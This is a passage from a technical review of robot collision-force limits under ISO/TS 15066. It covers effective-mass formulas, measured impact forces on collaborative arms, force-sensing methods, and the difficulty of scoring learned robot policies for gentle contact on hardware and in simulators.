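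The correction makes robots much slower. In their January review, Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm common in research laboratories, over a 5 cm grid of positions and 20 directions of impact. If the robot has to allow for clamping, its average speed limit for contact with the chest falls to 49% of the limit for free contact, nearly all because the force limit is halved. For the hand, it falls to 26%, because a clamped hand also cannot recoil. A robot that cannot detect which body part it might hit, or whether that part is trapped, has to assume it could hit a trapped face. For the Panda, that means a limit of about 0.10 m/s, using the standard's estimate of the robot's mass.

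### How heavy is a moving arm?

The remaining number in the formula is the effective mass of the robot. The standard offers a simple rule, half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole mass of the load:

$$m_R = \frac{m_{\text{moving}}}{2} + m_{\text{load}}$$

An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg gripper and workpiece would have the 9 kg of the example.

A uniform 12 kg steel bar hinged at one end shows why no fixed number can be right. The rule assigns it 6 kg. Someone who stops the swinging bar at its tip feels an effective mass of 4 kg, because the material near the hinge barely moves. Someone who stops it halfway along feels 16 kg, though the bar moves only half as fast there. If the tip hits a hand along the bar's length, the hinge can't give way, and the effective mass is limited only by what the hinge is bolted to.

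A robot arm is a chain of such bars. Its effective mass depends on the angles of its joints, $q$, and on the direction of impact, which the unit vector $u$ describes:

$$m_u(q) = \left(u^{T} J(q)\, M(q)^{-1} J(q)^{T} u\right)^{-1}$$

Here $M(q)$ is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard it is to accelerate each joint. $J(q)$ is the Jacobian, which converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. If the joints can easily yield in the direction $u$, the expression in brackets is large and the effective mass is small. If the arm is almost straight and the impact comes along its length, the expression approaches zero and the effective mass becomes very large.

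The simple rule is usually conservative. Benzi and colleagues regard it as one of the main reasons collaborative robots are so slow. For the Panda it gives 5.5 kg, which is more than the arm's effective mass in most postures. In Zanella and colleagues' calculations, using the rule instead of the posture-dependent formula lowers the average speed limit for free contact with the chest to 57% of its value. For a free hand, the same change lowers the limit only to 90%, because the reduced mass is then close to the mass of the hand, whatever the robot weighs.

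The rule is unsafe in any posture and direction where the true effective mass exceeds the rule's value. Suppose the 9 kg arm from the example is nearly outstretched and has an effective mass of 20 kg. At 0.34 m/s, the speed that should limit a short impact on a trapped hand to 280 N, the force would be about 420 N. To exclude the worst cases, the specification advises designers to avoid any contact in nearly outstretched postures, according to *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) on conflicting interpretations of the document. An integrator can follow this advice by checking a fixed, programmed path, but nobody can check the path of a learned policy in advance.

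The posture-dependent formula needs an accurate inertia matrix, which manufacturers often do not publish. Even the simple rule needs the masses of the joints. Kirschner and colleagues wanted to apply it to four commercial arms but found reliable manufacturer's figures for only one, the UR10e from Universal Robots.

### Measured forces across a workspace

In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) tested whether any of this predicts real forces. They drove two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down into a force-measuring device fixed to a table. The device had the stiffness of a hand, 75 N/mm, and a layer of damping material. They varied the distance from the robot's base, the height above it and the speed (from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s), and recorded 934 impacts.

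At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% within the workspace. It was highest low down and close to the base, and fell as the contact point moved outwards and upwards. Rotating the whole arm about its base made almost no difference.

The researchers then fitted a curve, which they call a collision-force map, that predicts the force from distance, height and speed. For the UR10e, 27 combinations of position and speed were enough to fit it, and in tests at other positions and speeds its predictions were never more than 6.4% off. At 0.25 m/s, the standard's formula predicts 265 N at every position, given the UR10e's 30 kg of moving parts, but the fitted curve gives about 465 N at the lowest and nearest point tested and about 175 N at the highest and farthest.

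The formula's speed limit is therefore too high in some parts of the workspace and too low in others. For a force limit of 280 N, it allows the UR10e to hit a trapped hand at 0.26 m/s. In the low corner near the base, the arm already produces about 400 N at 0.20 m/s, so an integrator who relies on the formula would break the force limit there. At 0.8 m out and 0.4 m up, the arm could move at 0.36 m/s and stay within the limit, so the formula would make it needlessly slow.

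The arm's effective mass, which depends on its posture, explains at least part of this pattern. Svarny and colleagues calculated this mass for a simplified three-link arm and found that it fell with distance and height much as the measured forces did. They leave open whether it explains the whole pattern. Their results apply only to downward impacts with the last joint of these two arms, and they do not expect the results to carry over to other robots or directions.

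### The arm's reaction to the collision

The collision model treats the robot as a freely moving block, but a real robot's motors may keep pushing during the impact, or its controller may detect the collision and stop or reverse the arm. Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026) count this among the formula's main limitations in *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox*, because a controller that reacts quickly can lower the impact force.

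A larger experiment shows how much the reaction matters. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, recorded 2,250 collisions in several directions, using the same two types of arm and a KUKA Cybertech, a conventional industrial robot that weighs about 255 kg. The measuring device was either fixed or mounted on a 5.3 kg sledge that could slide away. Some runs used a soft, pressure-sensitive cover that could trigger a stop.

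With the measuring device fixed, an ordinary safety stop triggered by the cover on the UR10e lowered the peak force by 10% on average compared with the bare arm, while an emergency stop lowered it by 56%. The robot reacted about equally fast in both cases, so the difference came from how it braked.

The researchers also estimated the robot's mass from the measurements by dividing the impulse (force added up over time) up to the peak by the speed before impact. For a freely moving block, this would give the block's mass. For the UR10e at low speeds, it gave values as high as 60 kg in two of the three directions, while the posture-dependent formula gave only 12.5 kg. Svarny and colleagues suspect that the controller caused the difference. If the motors keep pushing while the arm slows down, they add to the impulse, and in a slow collision this extra push is large compared with the arm's momentum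 before impact.

Tests with the heavy industrial robot, the Cybertech, confirm the model's central point about recoil. The robot's weight hardly matters as long as the body part is light and can move away. When the device could slide, the contact force stayed below 280 N at speeds of up to 0.6 m/s, even without a cover on the robot. With the device fixed, the force exceeded 500 N in one direction at speeds above 0.30 m/s, although the robot had a cover that triggered a stop.

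Softness helps too. Svarny and colleagues extend the speed formula with a term for the energy that a soft cover absorbs:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{F_{\max}^2}{\mu k} + \frac{k_s d_s^2}{\mu}}$$

Here $k_s$ is the stiffness of the cover and $d_s$ is how far it can compress. A cover with 16 mm of travel and a stiffness of 3 N/mm would double the UR10e's speed limit for sustained contact with a trapped hand, from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. In the measurements, a cover that did not trigger a stop lowered the UR10e's peak force by about 40% when the device could slide, but by only 6% when the device was fixed.

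### One trapped hand, several speed limits

Even a perfect collision model would not resolve an ambiguity in the specification, which Kirschner and colleagues point out defines its two kinds of contact twice. Early in the document, contact is quasi-static if the body part cannot move away and transient if it can. Fourteen pages later, the definitions also describe quasi-static contact as long and transient contact as short.

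The two versions conflict when a robot hits a trapped hand and immediately springs back. Under one version the contact is quasi-static because the hand cannot recoil, and under the other it is transient because the force lasts much less than half a second. This is common because many modern arms retreat when they detect a collision. In the 2020 experiment by Svarny and colleagues, the UR10e bounced off the fixed device every time, while the KUKA stayed in contact and oscillated. They suggest that the 280 N limit could apply to the UR10e and the 140 N limit to the KUKA, even for the same task in the same place.

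Kirschner and colleagues worked out what different readings of the specification would allow. If the contact is classed as transient, using the hand's ordinary mass of 0.6 kg gives a speed limit of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s, depending on the robot, while treating the trapped hand as immovable gives 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. The specification has no formula for quasi-static contact, so a reader who classes the contact that way has to measure the force and may then compare it with either 140 N or 280 N.

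They tested these speeds on four arms with a device that imitates a trapped hand. They did not try the fastest reading, because they expected the force to exceed the device's maximum of 500 N. The table gives the forces they measured when they treated the hand as immovable, at speeds meant to keep the force at or below 280 N.

| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Force near the centre of the workspace (N) | Force farther out (N) |
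|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

All four robots exceeded the limit near the centre, the Techman by more than 50%. The speeds in the table are about 8% lower than those the formula gives for the listed masses, so the formula was, if anything, worse than these results indicate.

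A more accurate estimate of the robot's mass led to higher contact forces. Kirschner and colleagues had a full dynamic model only for the Franka arm, which gave a posture-dependent effective mass of 2.9 kg instead of the 5.5 kg from the simple rule. The formula then allowed 0.55 m/s, and the measured force rose to 413 N near the centre and 347 N farther out. The simple rule's overestimate of the mass had partly compensated for whatever else the formula leaves out. Anyone who replaces the rule with the more accurate mass, as many researchers recommend, should check the result with measurements.

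Kirschner and colleagues conclude that, for the back, the formula mostly overestimates the force and slows robots down unnecessarily. Their measurements do not support this well. With the standard's stiffness for the back (35 N/mm) and a limit of 420 N, the formula would let the Franka arm hit a trapped back at about 0.95 m/s, but they tested it at 0.40 m/s. At that speed the formula predicts about 176 N, and they measured 191 N and 147 N. The forces were far below 420 N mainly because the arm was moving at less than half the speed the formula allows.

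They recommend that integrators stop using the formula for short impacts on trapped body parts and measure the force instead. They estimate that measuring takes more than five hours for three contact points and two body parts, and an integrator has to repeat the work whenever the installation changes. They also propose separate terms for whether a body part can move and for how long the force lasts. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the old methods unchanged and did not settle the matter.

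### Why a speed cap is not enough for a learned policy

The same speed can produce very different forces, so a learned policy's speed alone does not show how gentle it is, even though speed is easy to read from a log and capping it is the most obvious way to make a policy gentle. Suppose a policy moves the example's 9 kg arm to lower a bowl towards a counter at 0.3 m/s. If the bowl bumps a hand that is free to move, the formula predicts about 60 N. If the hand is lying on the counter under the bowl, it predicts about 250 N, and if the arm's posture also raises its effective mass to 20 kg, about 370 N. Only the last force exceeds the 280 N limit for a short impact. If the arm keeps pressing on the trapped hand, however, the limit falls to 140 N.

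In household tasks, the main concern is a trapped hand. Robots spend much of their time lowering things onto counters, pushing things into cupboards and closing drawers, and each of these motions can trap a hand against a hard surface.

Posture is also harder to control than in a factory. An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper in the same place with its elbow in many positions, each of which gives a different effective mass. If a policy outputs only gripper motion, the software that converts its commands into joint movements sets the elbow position. Two rollouts with the same gripper speed may therefore end in collisions of different force, and so may two policies run with different control software.

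A policy that sends 20 commands a second usually can't react before the contact force peaks. Its commands are 50 milliseconds apart, and in the model the force peaks about 17 milliseconds after first contact on a trapped hand and about 4 milliseconds after on a free hand. The policy determines how the arm approaches, and the arm's own controller determines how it responds to the contact until the next command arrives, so a score based on peak force measures both.

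The formula also explains why the force in an empty scene differs from the force on a person, because $k$ is the stiffness of whatever the robot hits. If a counter and the bowl together are ten times as stiff as a hand, a motion that would press a trapped hand with 250 N produces nearly 800 N against the counter. Comparing that reading directly with the limit for a hand would greatly overstate the danger of the motion, while a reading from a collision with a cushion would understate it.

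Researchers could correct for this if they logged the speed, the direction of impact and the joint angles at each contact. A simulator already has the arm's inertia matrix, so it can compute the effective mass, and the formula then gives the force that the same motion would exert on a free or trapped hand. This estimate would have a wide margin of error. In the tests by Kirschner and colleagues, the same calculation with the posture-dependent mass underestimated the force by more than 130 N for a real arm near the centre of its workspace.

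## Measuring contact force on a real arm

The collision formula can be wrong by more than 100 N, so the force of a robot's impact has to be measured. Integrators place an artificial body part in the robot's path and record the force on it. Researchers who test learned policies more often use the arm's own sensors, because these can record every rollout and add nothing to the scene. But the standard's limits apply directly only to force on the artificial body part. Readings from the arm's sensors need several corrections before they can be compared with those limits, and the sensors don't detect some contacts.

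### An artificial hand on a stand

The instrument is a physical copy of the spring in the collision model. A plate rests on a spring, and guides let the plate move only along the spring's axis. A load cell below the spring measures the total force. A soft pad on the plate imitates skin and flesh, and a thin film on the pad records the pressure across the contact area. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes an early prototype built at NIST, the US standards institute, while ISO was still drafting its specification.

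The spring and pad depend on the body part. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) pairs a 75 N/mm spring with a fairly hard 7 mm pad for the hand, and a 10 N/mm spring with a much softer 21 mm pad for the abdomen. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) puts the hard pad's stiffness at about 130 N/mm, which gives the artificial hand a combined stiffness of about 48 N/mm. The collision formula uses 75 N/mm for a hand, the stiffness of the spring alone, so the measured force should be about 20% below the formula's prediction. In Svarny and colleagues' force map, however, the readings near the robot's base were well above the prediction.

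*Robotics — Collaborative applications* (ISO/PAS 5672:2023) specifies the instrument and how to use it, and supports Annex N of ISO 10218-2. It applies to professional robots in industry and services. Consumer robots are outside its scope, but testers may use its methods on them if they judge the methods suitable. It also excludes friction and shearing, so it has no test for a gripper that drags a hand along the edge of a counter.

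### From contact point to verdict

COVR, an EU research project on robot safety, published free protocols for these measurements. One of them, *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021), covers clamping. Suppose an arm lowers parts into a tray, and a worker might reach in to straighten one. The integrator uses the risk assessment to choose the contact point, which is where the arm is most likely to trap the worker's hand on its programmed path.

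The robot then runs for an hour to warm up. It carries its real gripper and workpiece and runs its final program, and the integrator switches off any force-reducing function that is not safety-rated. The instrument stands at the contact point on a support at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, or 1,500 N/mm for the hand. The instrument's plate squarely faces the oncoming part of the robot. The integrator moves the arm back along its path, far enough for it to reach full speed before impact, starts the recording and runs the program. The integrator then repeats the measurement twice.

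A low-pass filter then removes rapid fluctuations from the force signal. DGUV recommends at least 1,000 samples a second and a filter cut-off of 100 Hz, because even very fast contacts normally contain no frequencies above about 100 Hz. The integrator also subtracts the small force the instrument registered before contact.

The highest force in the first 0.5 seconds after contact must stay within the limit for a knock, and the highest force after that must stay within the limit for pressing.

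Pressure is harder to separate in this way. The film in COVR's protocol records only the highest pressure at each spot, not when it occurred. The protocol therefore compares that pressure with both limits, so a brief peak at first contact can exceed the stricter limit for pressing. A test passes only if all three repeats stay below every limit.

A free impact needs a different set-up because a hand that can recoil does not behave like a plate on a rigid stand. ISO allows either an instrument with a movable measuring unit or a fixed instrument whose result is converted. DGUV prefers to fix the instrument even for free impacts because the results are easier to reproduce.

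### Errors in the reference measurement

The instrument that Svarny and colleagues used measures forces from 20 to 500 N with an error of at most 3 N, but differences between instruments are larger. When DGUV compared devices from several manufacturers under the same load, the maximum force they measured typically differed by 5 to 10%, or 14 to 28 N at the 280 N limit. Results also vary with how people carry out the test. In *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) had several laboratories perform the same test because the exact procedure was still unclear to users.

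The upper end of the range also affects published results. Svarny and colleagues discarded every measurement above 500 N, so their force map leaves out the hardest collisions.

Specialists disagree about how many springs a tester needs. In 2017, DGUV reported that changing the spring altered the measured force only slightly, and concluded that the 75 N/mm spring may be enough if the robot cannot reach the head or neck. The small change is surprising because the collision formula predicts a force about a third lower when a 25 N/mm spring replaces the 75 N/mm one under the same pad. A likely explanation, offered by IFA, is that in many systems the effective mass rises when the contact is softer, which would offset part of the drop. IFA recommends measuring at least twice, once with a hard set-up and once with a soft one.

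IFA's table also shows why a force reading means little without the stiffness of the instrument. For each body part, it calculates the energy that the tissue can absorb between the force at which the robot detects a collision, $F_D$, and the maximum permitted force. It then finds the reading $F_{\text{new}}$ at which an instrument of stiffness $k$ has absorbed the same energy:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}k\,\Delta x^2 + F_D\,\Delta x, \qquad \Delta x = \frac{F_{\text{new}} - F_D}{k}$$

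If the limits are based on the newer volunteer experiments and the detection threshold is 50 N, an instrument with a 75 N/mm spring may read up to 250 N for the back of the hand. For the most sensitive point on the arm, an instrument with a 25 N/mm spring may read up to 150 N.

### Measuring a policy that has no fixed path

The procedure assumes that the robot repeats the same motion. COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program, but a learned policy may take a slightly different path in every rollout, so the instrument would often be in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. The instrument would also be visible to the policy's cameras, and the policy might behave differently with an unfamiliar metal device on the counter.

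A researcher could avoid both problems by recording the joint movements in a rollout and replaying them against the instrument with the policy switched off. The peak force should be realistic, since the policy could rarely have reacted before the peak. The force after half a second would be less reliable, because by then the policy might have made the arm back away or push harder.

COVR's protocol also requires the tester to run a robot at maximum speed if it has no safety function that limits collision energy, even if the task never requires that speed. Under this rule, a test of a learned policy would measure the arm and its speed limit, and would not show whether the policy had learned to move gently.

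### A force sensor in the wrist

A six-axis force-torque sensor between the arm and the gripper measures force along three directions and torque about three axes. It is the most direct way for a robot to measure what its gripper presses against. However, it also carries the weight of the gripper and whatever the gripper holds. With the mass $m$ of everything beyond the sensor, the contact force is

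$$F_{\text{contact}} = F_{\text{sensor}} - F_{\text{bias}} - m(g - a)$$

where $F_{\text{bias}}$ is the sensor's zero error, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ is the acceleration of the gripper, both as vectors. A gripper and object of 1 kg together add almost 10 N, and the direction of this load relative to the sensor changes whenever the wrist turns. When a policy picks up an object of unknown weight, the software has to estimate the new mass before its readings are correct again.

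The acceleration term matters most in a collision, when the contact force stops both the gripper and the arm behind it. The part of the force that stops the gripper doesn't pass through the sensor. In the earlier example, the gripper and workpiece account for 1 kg of the arm's 9 kg effective mass, so this part is about a ninth of the total. If that arm hits a trapped hand with 250 N, a sensor corrected only for gravity would read about 220 N. A heavier gripper would make the error larger.

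Cost is another obstacle. According to *FACTR 2* (2026), a paper on force sensing for low-cost arms, a wrist sensor can cost more than the arm itself. Softer, cheaper sensors exist, but the paper notes that their materials are not designed for the larger forces that often occur at the gripper.

### Force from the joints

Some research arms have a torque sensor in each joint, and most others at least report motor current, which is roughly proportional to motor torque. In both cases, software estimates contact by subtraction. *FACTR 2* gives the formula as

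$$\tau_{\text{ext}} = \tau_m - \left[M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) + \tau_{\text{other}}\right]$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the measured joint torque, and the terms in brackets add up to the torque the same movement would need in free air. The first term accelerates the arm, the second accounts for centrifugal and Coriolis effects, the third holds the arm up against gravity, and the last covers everything else, mainly friction. Subtracting their sum from the measured torque leaves the *residual*, which is attributed to contact. If the shoulder joint needs 30 N·m to hold the arm out but the measured torque is 70 N·m, the other 40 N·m must come from something the arm is pressing on.

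The formula needs the joints' acceleration $\ddot q$, which software usually obtains by differentiating the measured position twice. This amplifies noise, as *Multi-Momentum Observer Contact Estimation for Bipedal Robots* (2024) explains. A *momentum observer* avoids the problem by tracking the arm's momentum, $p = M(q)\dot q$, which requires only speed. It compares the momentum that the known torques should have produced with the momentum the arm actually has:

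$$r(t) = K\left[\int_0^t \left(\tau_m + C^T\dot q - g - \tau_{\text{other}} - r\right)ds - \big(p(t) - p(0)\big)\right]$$

The result $r$ estimates the contact torque, and the gain $K$ sets how quickly $r$ adjusts. Differentiating the equation gives $\dot r = K(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$, so the estimate follows the true torque with a delay of about $1/K$, like the output of a simple low-pass filter.

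A last step converts torques at the joints into a force at the gripper. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat F_{\text{ext}} = \left(J^T(q)\right)^{\#}\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from the previous section and $\#$ denotes a pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting force when the arm has more joints than it needs. The equation assumes that the contact is at the gripper. Suppose the 40 N·m at the shoulder comes from a forearm that presses on someone 0.4 m from the joint, with a force of 100 N. If the gripper is 0.8 m from the joint and the software considers only this torque, it reports 50 N.

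### What else ends up in the residual

Any error in the model of the arm shows up as contact force. *FACTR 2* lists nonlinear friction, play in the gears, temperature effects, uneven motor torque and sensor noise among the causes of such errors. An undeclared payload has the same effect. A 1 kg jar held 0.8 m from the shoulder adds almost 8 N·m of torque at that joint, which the software would register as a push of about 10 N at the gripper.

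Friction is the worst of these in arms with high gear ratios and no joint torque sensors. *Proprioceptive External Torque Learning for Floating Base Robot* (2023) points out that friction can then dominate the torque at a joint, so the calculation needs an accurate friction model. Friction is also a problem in better arms. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026), which tests a Franka arm against a force sensor, concludes that a conventional momentum observer cannot reliably replace the sensor because of friction and other effects missing from the model. In another comparison with directly measured force, *Differentiable Compliant Contact Primitives for Estimation and Model Predictive Control* (2023) found electrical noise, a slowly varying error from the gravity model, and sudden jumps when the arm stopped moving. The jumps are a problem for a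 contact score because arms often stop when they touch something.

*FACTR 2* replaces the model of the arm with a neural network. The researchers let the arm move for about ten minutes without touching anything and trained the network to predict motor torque from recent positions and speeds. They attribute any torque the network does not predict to contact. Because the network uses a short history, it can learn effects such as friction that depends on earlier movement. The paper reports estimates close to those of dedicated joint-torque sensors. On the Franka arm, however, the researchers compared the network's contact estimates with the arm's own factory estimate of external torque, so the test shows agreement between two internal estimates. They could not run this test on the Piper, a $2,500 arm, because it has no torque sensors to provide a reference.

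Reported errors can be very small. *NeuralActuator* (2026) reports an average force error of 0.26 to 0.42 N for a Franka arm lifting and holding objects of 200 to 600 g, which weigh 2 to 6 N. The calculation used a later state from the recording, which would not be available in live operation. The result is good evidence that software can estimate the weight of a light object from a recording, but little evidence that it can measure a 200 N impact lasting a few hundredths of a second.

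### Short impacts and slow estimates

The delay $1/K$ makes a momentum observer poorly suited to measuring impacts. *Hold Before You Step* (2026), a paper on how humanoid robots resist a push, uses a gain of 30 per second, which gives a cut-off frequency of about 5 Hz, compared with 100 Hz for the instrument's filter. In the paper's tests, the robot took 30 to 40 milliseconds to respond to a push when it used the momentum observer, and 10 to 15 milliseconds when it used a faster method.

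In the collision model, an arm with an effective mass of 9 kg exerts a force on a trapped hand that rises and falls as half a sine wave in about 34 milliseconds. The table shows how much of the peak force an otherwise perfect observer would detect.

| Collision | Duration (ms) | Share of peak at gain 30 | Reading for a true peak of 280 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped hand | 34 | 43% | 120 N |
| Free hand | 9 | 15% | 41 N |

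Both readings look harmless, although each collision is right at the limit. Raising the gain to 200 per second would recover about 90% of the peak on the trapped hand, but it would also let more noise through. A researcher who knows the gain could instead calculate the true torque from $\tau_{\text{ext}} = r + \dot r/K$, but this would also increase the noise.

Logging can also miss the peak force. A log with one force reading per policy step may have gaps of 50 milliseconds, long enough to miss the whole collision. It is better to store the highest force between steps, but the arm's controller must then sample force much faster than the policy runs. A wrist sensor with a fast enough output has an advantage here because it measures force without an observer.

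### Contacts that leave no reading

Even a fast and accurate sensor registers only the forces that reach it.

| Measurement | Contacts covered | Contacts missed |
|---|---|---|
| External instrument | The point where it stands | Everything else the robot touches |
| Wrist sensor | Gripper and held object | Elbow, forearm and upper arm |
| Joint torques or motor currents | Most of the arm, gripper and held object | Pushes that barely load any joint |
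| Pressure-sensitive cover | The parts it covers | Bare parts, including many tools |

If a robot's elbow struck someone while its gripper moved freely, its wrist sensor would not register the contact. Joint torques would reveal the collision, although the software might locate it at the wrong place on the arm.

Joint torques give a poor estimate of contact force when the arm is almost straight, because a push along its length passes close to the joint axes and produces hardly any torque. The arm's effective mass is also greatest in this posture, because both effects come from the same property of the Jacobian. The estimate is therefore least reliable when a collision at a given speed would exert the most force.

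Force measurements at the wrist or the arm's joints would miss a finger caught between a gripper's jaws, because the jaws push on the finger with equal and opposite forces that cancel before they reach the wrist. Only the gripper's motor current or a sensor in its jaws could show how hard it squeezes. A household policy closes its gripper in nearly every task, so a score meant to cover clamped hands needs one of these measurements.

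A cover with pressure sensors can locate a contact anywhere on its surface. One of the covers that Svarny and colleagues tested needed a touch of only 2 N to trigger at the point of impact, but up to 8 N in the surrounding area. However, *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that the cover's pressure readings are a poor measure of force because its sensitivity is uneven.

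### An estimate tested against the instrument

Rustler and colleagues used such a cover only to detect which part of a UR10e arm had touched something. Their software then calculated the force from the collision formula, using the speed and mass of that part, and stopped the robot only if the force was above the limit. In a mock pick-and-place task at 600 mm/s, the robot took 8 seconds on average, compared with 14.5 seconds when it stopped at every touch.

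To check the estimates, the researchers drove the arm 60 times at 400 mm/s onto an instrument fixed to a table. They put 30 mm of foam on the instrument because the arm's internal safety system interrupted the test without it. They estimate that the foam lowered the forces by about 20%.

| Source of the force | Force (N) |
|---|---|
| Instrument with foam, average of 60 impacts | 98 ± 44 |
| Instrument, corrected for the foam | 117 ± 53 |
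| Formula with posture-dependent effective mass | 175 |
| Formula with half the mass of the links up to the contact | 210 |

Rustler and colleagues conclude that both estimates are conservative, since they are above both the measured average and the 140 N limit for pressing. The spread of the forces weakens this conclusion, because a safety margin has to hold for individual impacts. If the corrected forces follow a normal distribution, about a third of the impacts were above 140 N and about one in seven was above the 175 N estimate.

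The inputs to the formula are also doubtful. The paper lists a single body mass, 5.6 kg, the mass of the hanging buckets it used to represent free human arms. If the calculation for the fixed instrument also used this value, it treated a clamped hand as one that could recoil. For an immovable hand, the formula would give about 240 and 360 N with the same robot masses, two to three times the measured average.

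A gap that large suggests that the set-up softened the impact more than the correction allows for. In the 2020 force map, a UR10e without a cover reached about 280 N at 0.36 m/s, even at a point where its impacts were relatively gentle. The cover, the foam and the stop command probably account for most of the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the formula is safe for a bare arm. The tests by Kirschner and colleagues, in which forces exceeded the formula's predictions, suggest that it isn't.

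For free impacts, Rustler and colleagues let the arm hit a hanging bucket and calculated the bucket's momentum from how far it swung. Dividing the momentum by the contact time gives the average force. For a contact of 20 milliseconds, the average was 126 N at 400 mm/s and 198 N at 600 mm/s, compared with estimates of 190 and 280 N from the formula with the posture-dependent mass. But the formula predicts peak force. If the force follows a half sine wave, its peak is 1.57 times its average, so the measured peaks would be about 198 and 311 N, slightly above the estimates. For a contact of 30 milliseconds, they would be 132 and 207 N, well below the estimates. The margin between the estimates and the measured peaks remains uncertain because the camera could only show that the contact lasted between 20 and 40 milliseconds.

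### Detecting a collision does not limit its force

The soft-skin experiments by Svarny and colleagues show that the force on a person can far exceed the threshold at which a robot detects contact. Their KUKA iiwa has torque sensors in every joint, and they set it to stop when the external torque exceeded 10 N·m. At half a metre from a joint, that corresponds to only 20 N. Yet with the strictest type of stop and no soft cover, some impacts on the fixed instrument came close to 400 N. The arm's momentum had already compressed the instrument's spring by the time the arm detected the contact and began to brake.

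When the torque sensors triggered a gentler stop and the cover triggered the strictest one, the peak contact force was on average 67% lower than without the cover. The cover detects a touch while its padding is still compressing, so the arm can begin braking before its hard surface hits.

With an emergency stop, the UR10e also no longer bounced off the instrument but stayed against it and kept pressing, at less than 140 N. The KUKA's sustained force exceeded 140 N in some tests, even with a cover. A log of only the peak force would not show these failures.

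The safety system's settings therefore matter as much to a policy's score as the sensor does. Two laboratories that run the same policy on the same model of arm may record different forces if one uses a stricter stopping threshold. Their success rates may also differ if that threshold keeps stopping the arm during contact that the task requires.

### Moving a simulator's force rules to hardware

Fan and colleagues examined what a real robot would need to supply the nine signals that SafeVLA-Bench's safety rules use. They grade three signals as available from standard equipment and five, including all three force signals, as available after recalibration. The ninth, the movement of bystander objects, needs an added sensor such as a tracking camera.

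| Simulated force | Hardware needed | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Arm or gripper against furniture | Joint torques or motor currents, plus a model of the scene to locate the contact | Separate forces when several contacts occur at once |
| Held object against furniture | Wrist sensor, corrected for the object's weight and inertia | Separate forces when several contacts occur at once |
| Highest force in any contact | Both of the above | Contacts between objects that the robot is not holding |

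A simulator reports the force between each pair of touching bodies, while the sensors on an arm measure only a combined force. If a held pot presses against the left and right sides of a cupboard with 250 N on each side, the simulator reports two contacts above SafeVLA-Bench's 200 N cap, but the wrist sensor may read close to zero because the opposing forces cancel.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge this loss of detail, but they grade signals only on whether they exist and how much calibration they need. How quickly a signal responds deserves as much attention. In their LIBERO simulations, the longest stretch above a force cap typically lasted a single control step, and a slow momentum observer would smooth out such a short event. They also grade joint torque as directly available even when it comes from motor current, which seems generous for cheap arms with a lot of gear friction.

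In their own hardware pilot, Fan and colleagues used an SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints and a gripper. They trained SmolVLA, a small open VLA, on 200 demonstrations and ran it 40 times on four tasks, each of which involved putting a packaged food or drink in a box. The arm has no wrist sensor or joint-torque sensors, and its motors' load readings are uncalibrated, so they could not score any of the three force rules or the joint-torque rule.

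The researchers scored two other rules from video, and one of them labelled each rollout once. Of the 26 successful rollouts, four broke a rule. In all four, the object slipped or fell before the intended release, and in one the robot also moved another object. The pilot shows that a real robot can succeed at a task while handling objects badly. It provides no evidence about contact force, so it cannot show whether the force violations in the simulator also occur on hardware.

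### Real policies with a force signal

Other groups have run learned policies on real arms that do measure or estimate force. The VLA from Parés-Morlans and colleagues used a wrist sensor to insert plugs and keys. *FACTR 2*, whose policies are not VLAs, recorded 250 demonstrations for each of five tasks on a pair of Piper arms. It used the estimated torque to find each moment of contact and the second before it, then trained the policy more often on those periods. The policy made over 17% more progress on the tasks than earlier policies that used force.

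Both groups score their policies by success or progress, but their recordings could probably be used to score force too. The wrist readings need the corrections for weight and inertia, and they cover only the gripper and what it holds. *FACTR 2* estimates torques and adds them up across the joints to decide whether the arm is touching anything. The same total can correspond to very different forces, depending on the arm's posture and the point of contact, so comparing it with a limit in newtons requires the Jacobian and the contact location. Pressing the arm against an external instrument in several postures, at slow and fast speeds, would show how accurate the converted values are.

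## What a simulator reports as contact force

A simulator computes a force for every contact in the scene, including those a wrist sensor would miss. The physics engine calculates these forces to stop solid objects from passing through each other. Very different forces can do that equally well, so a scene that looks realistic on video may still contain unrealistic forces.

LIBERO and RoboCasa both run on the MuJoCo physics engine, while some other benchmarks, such as RoboTwin, run on NVIDIA's PhysX. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a physics step of 2 ms in LIBERO and RoboCasa and 4 ms in RoboTwin. A policy that sends 20 commands a second in LIBERO therefore sends one every 25 physics steps.

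### Rigid contact and the length of a step

The simplest assumption is that objects are perfectly rigid. A rigid body can't compress, so its speed would have to change instantly on contact, which would require an infinite force. Physics engines avoid this by solving, at each time step, for impulses (force multiplied by time) that leave no two bodies moving into each other. To report a force, they divide the impulse by the length of the step.

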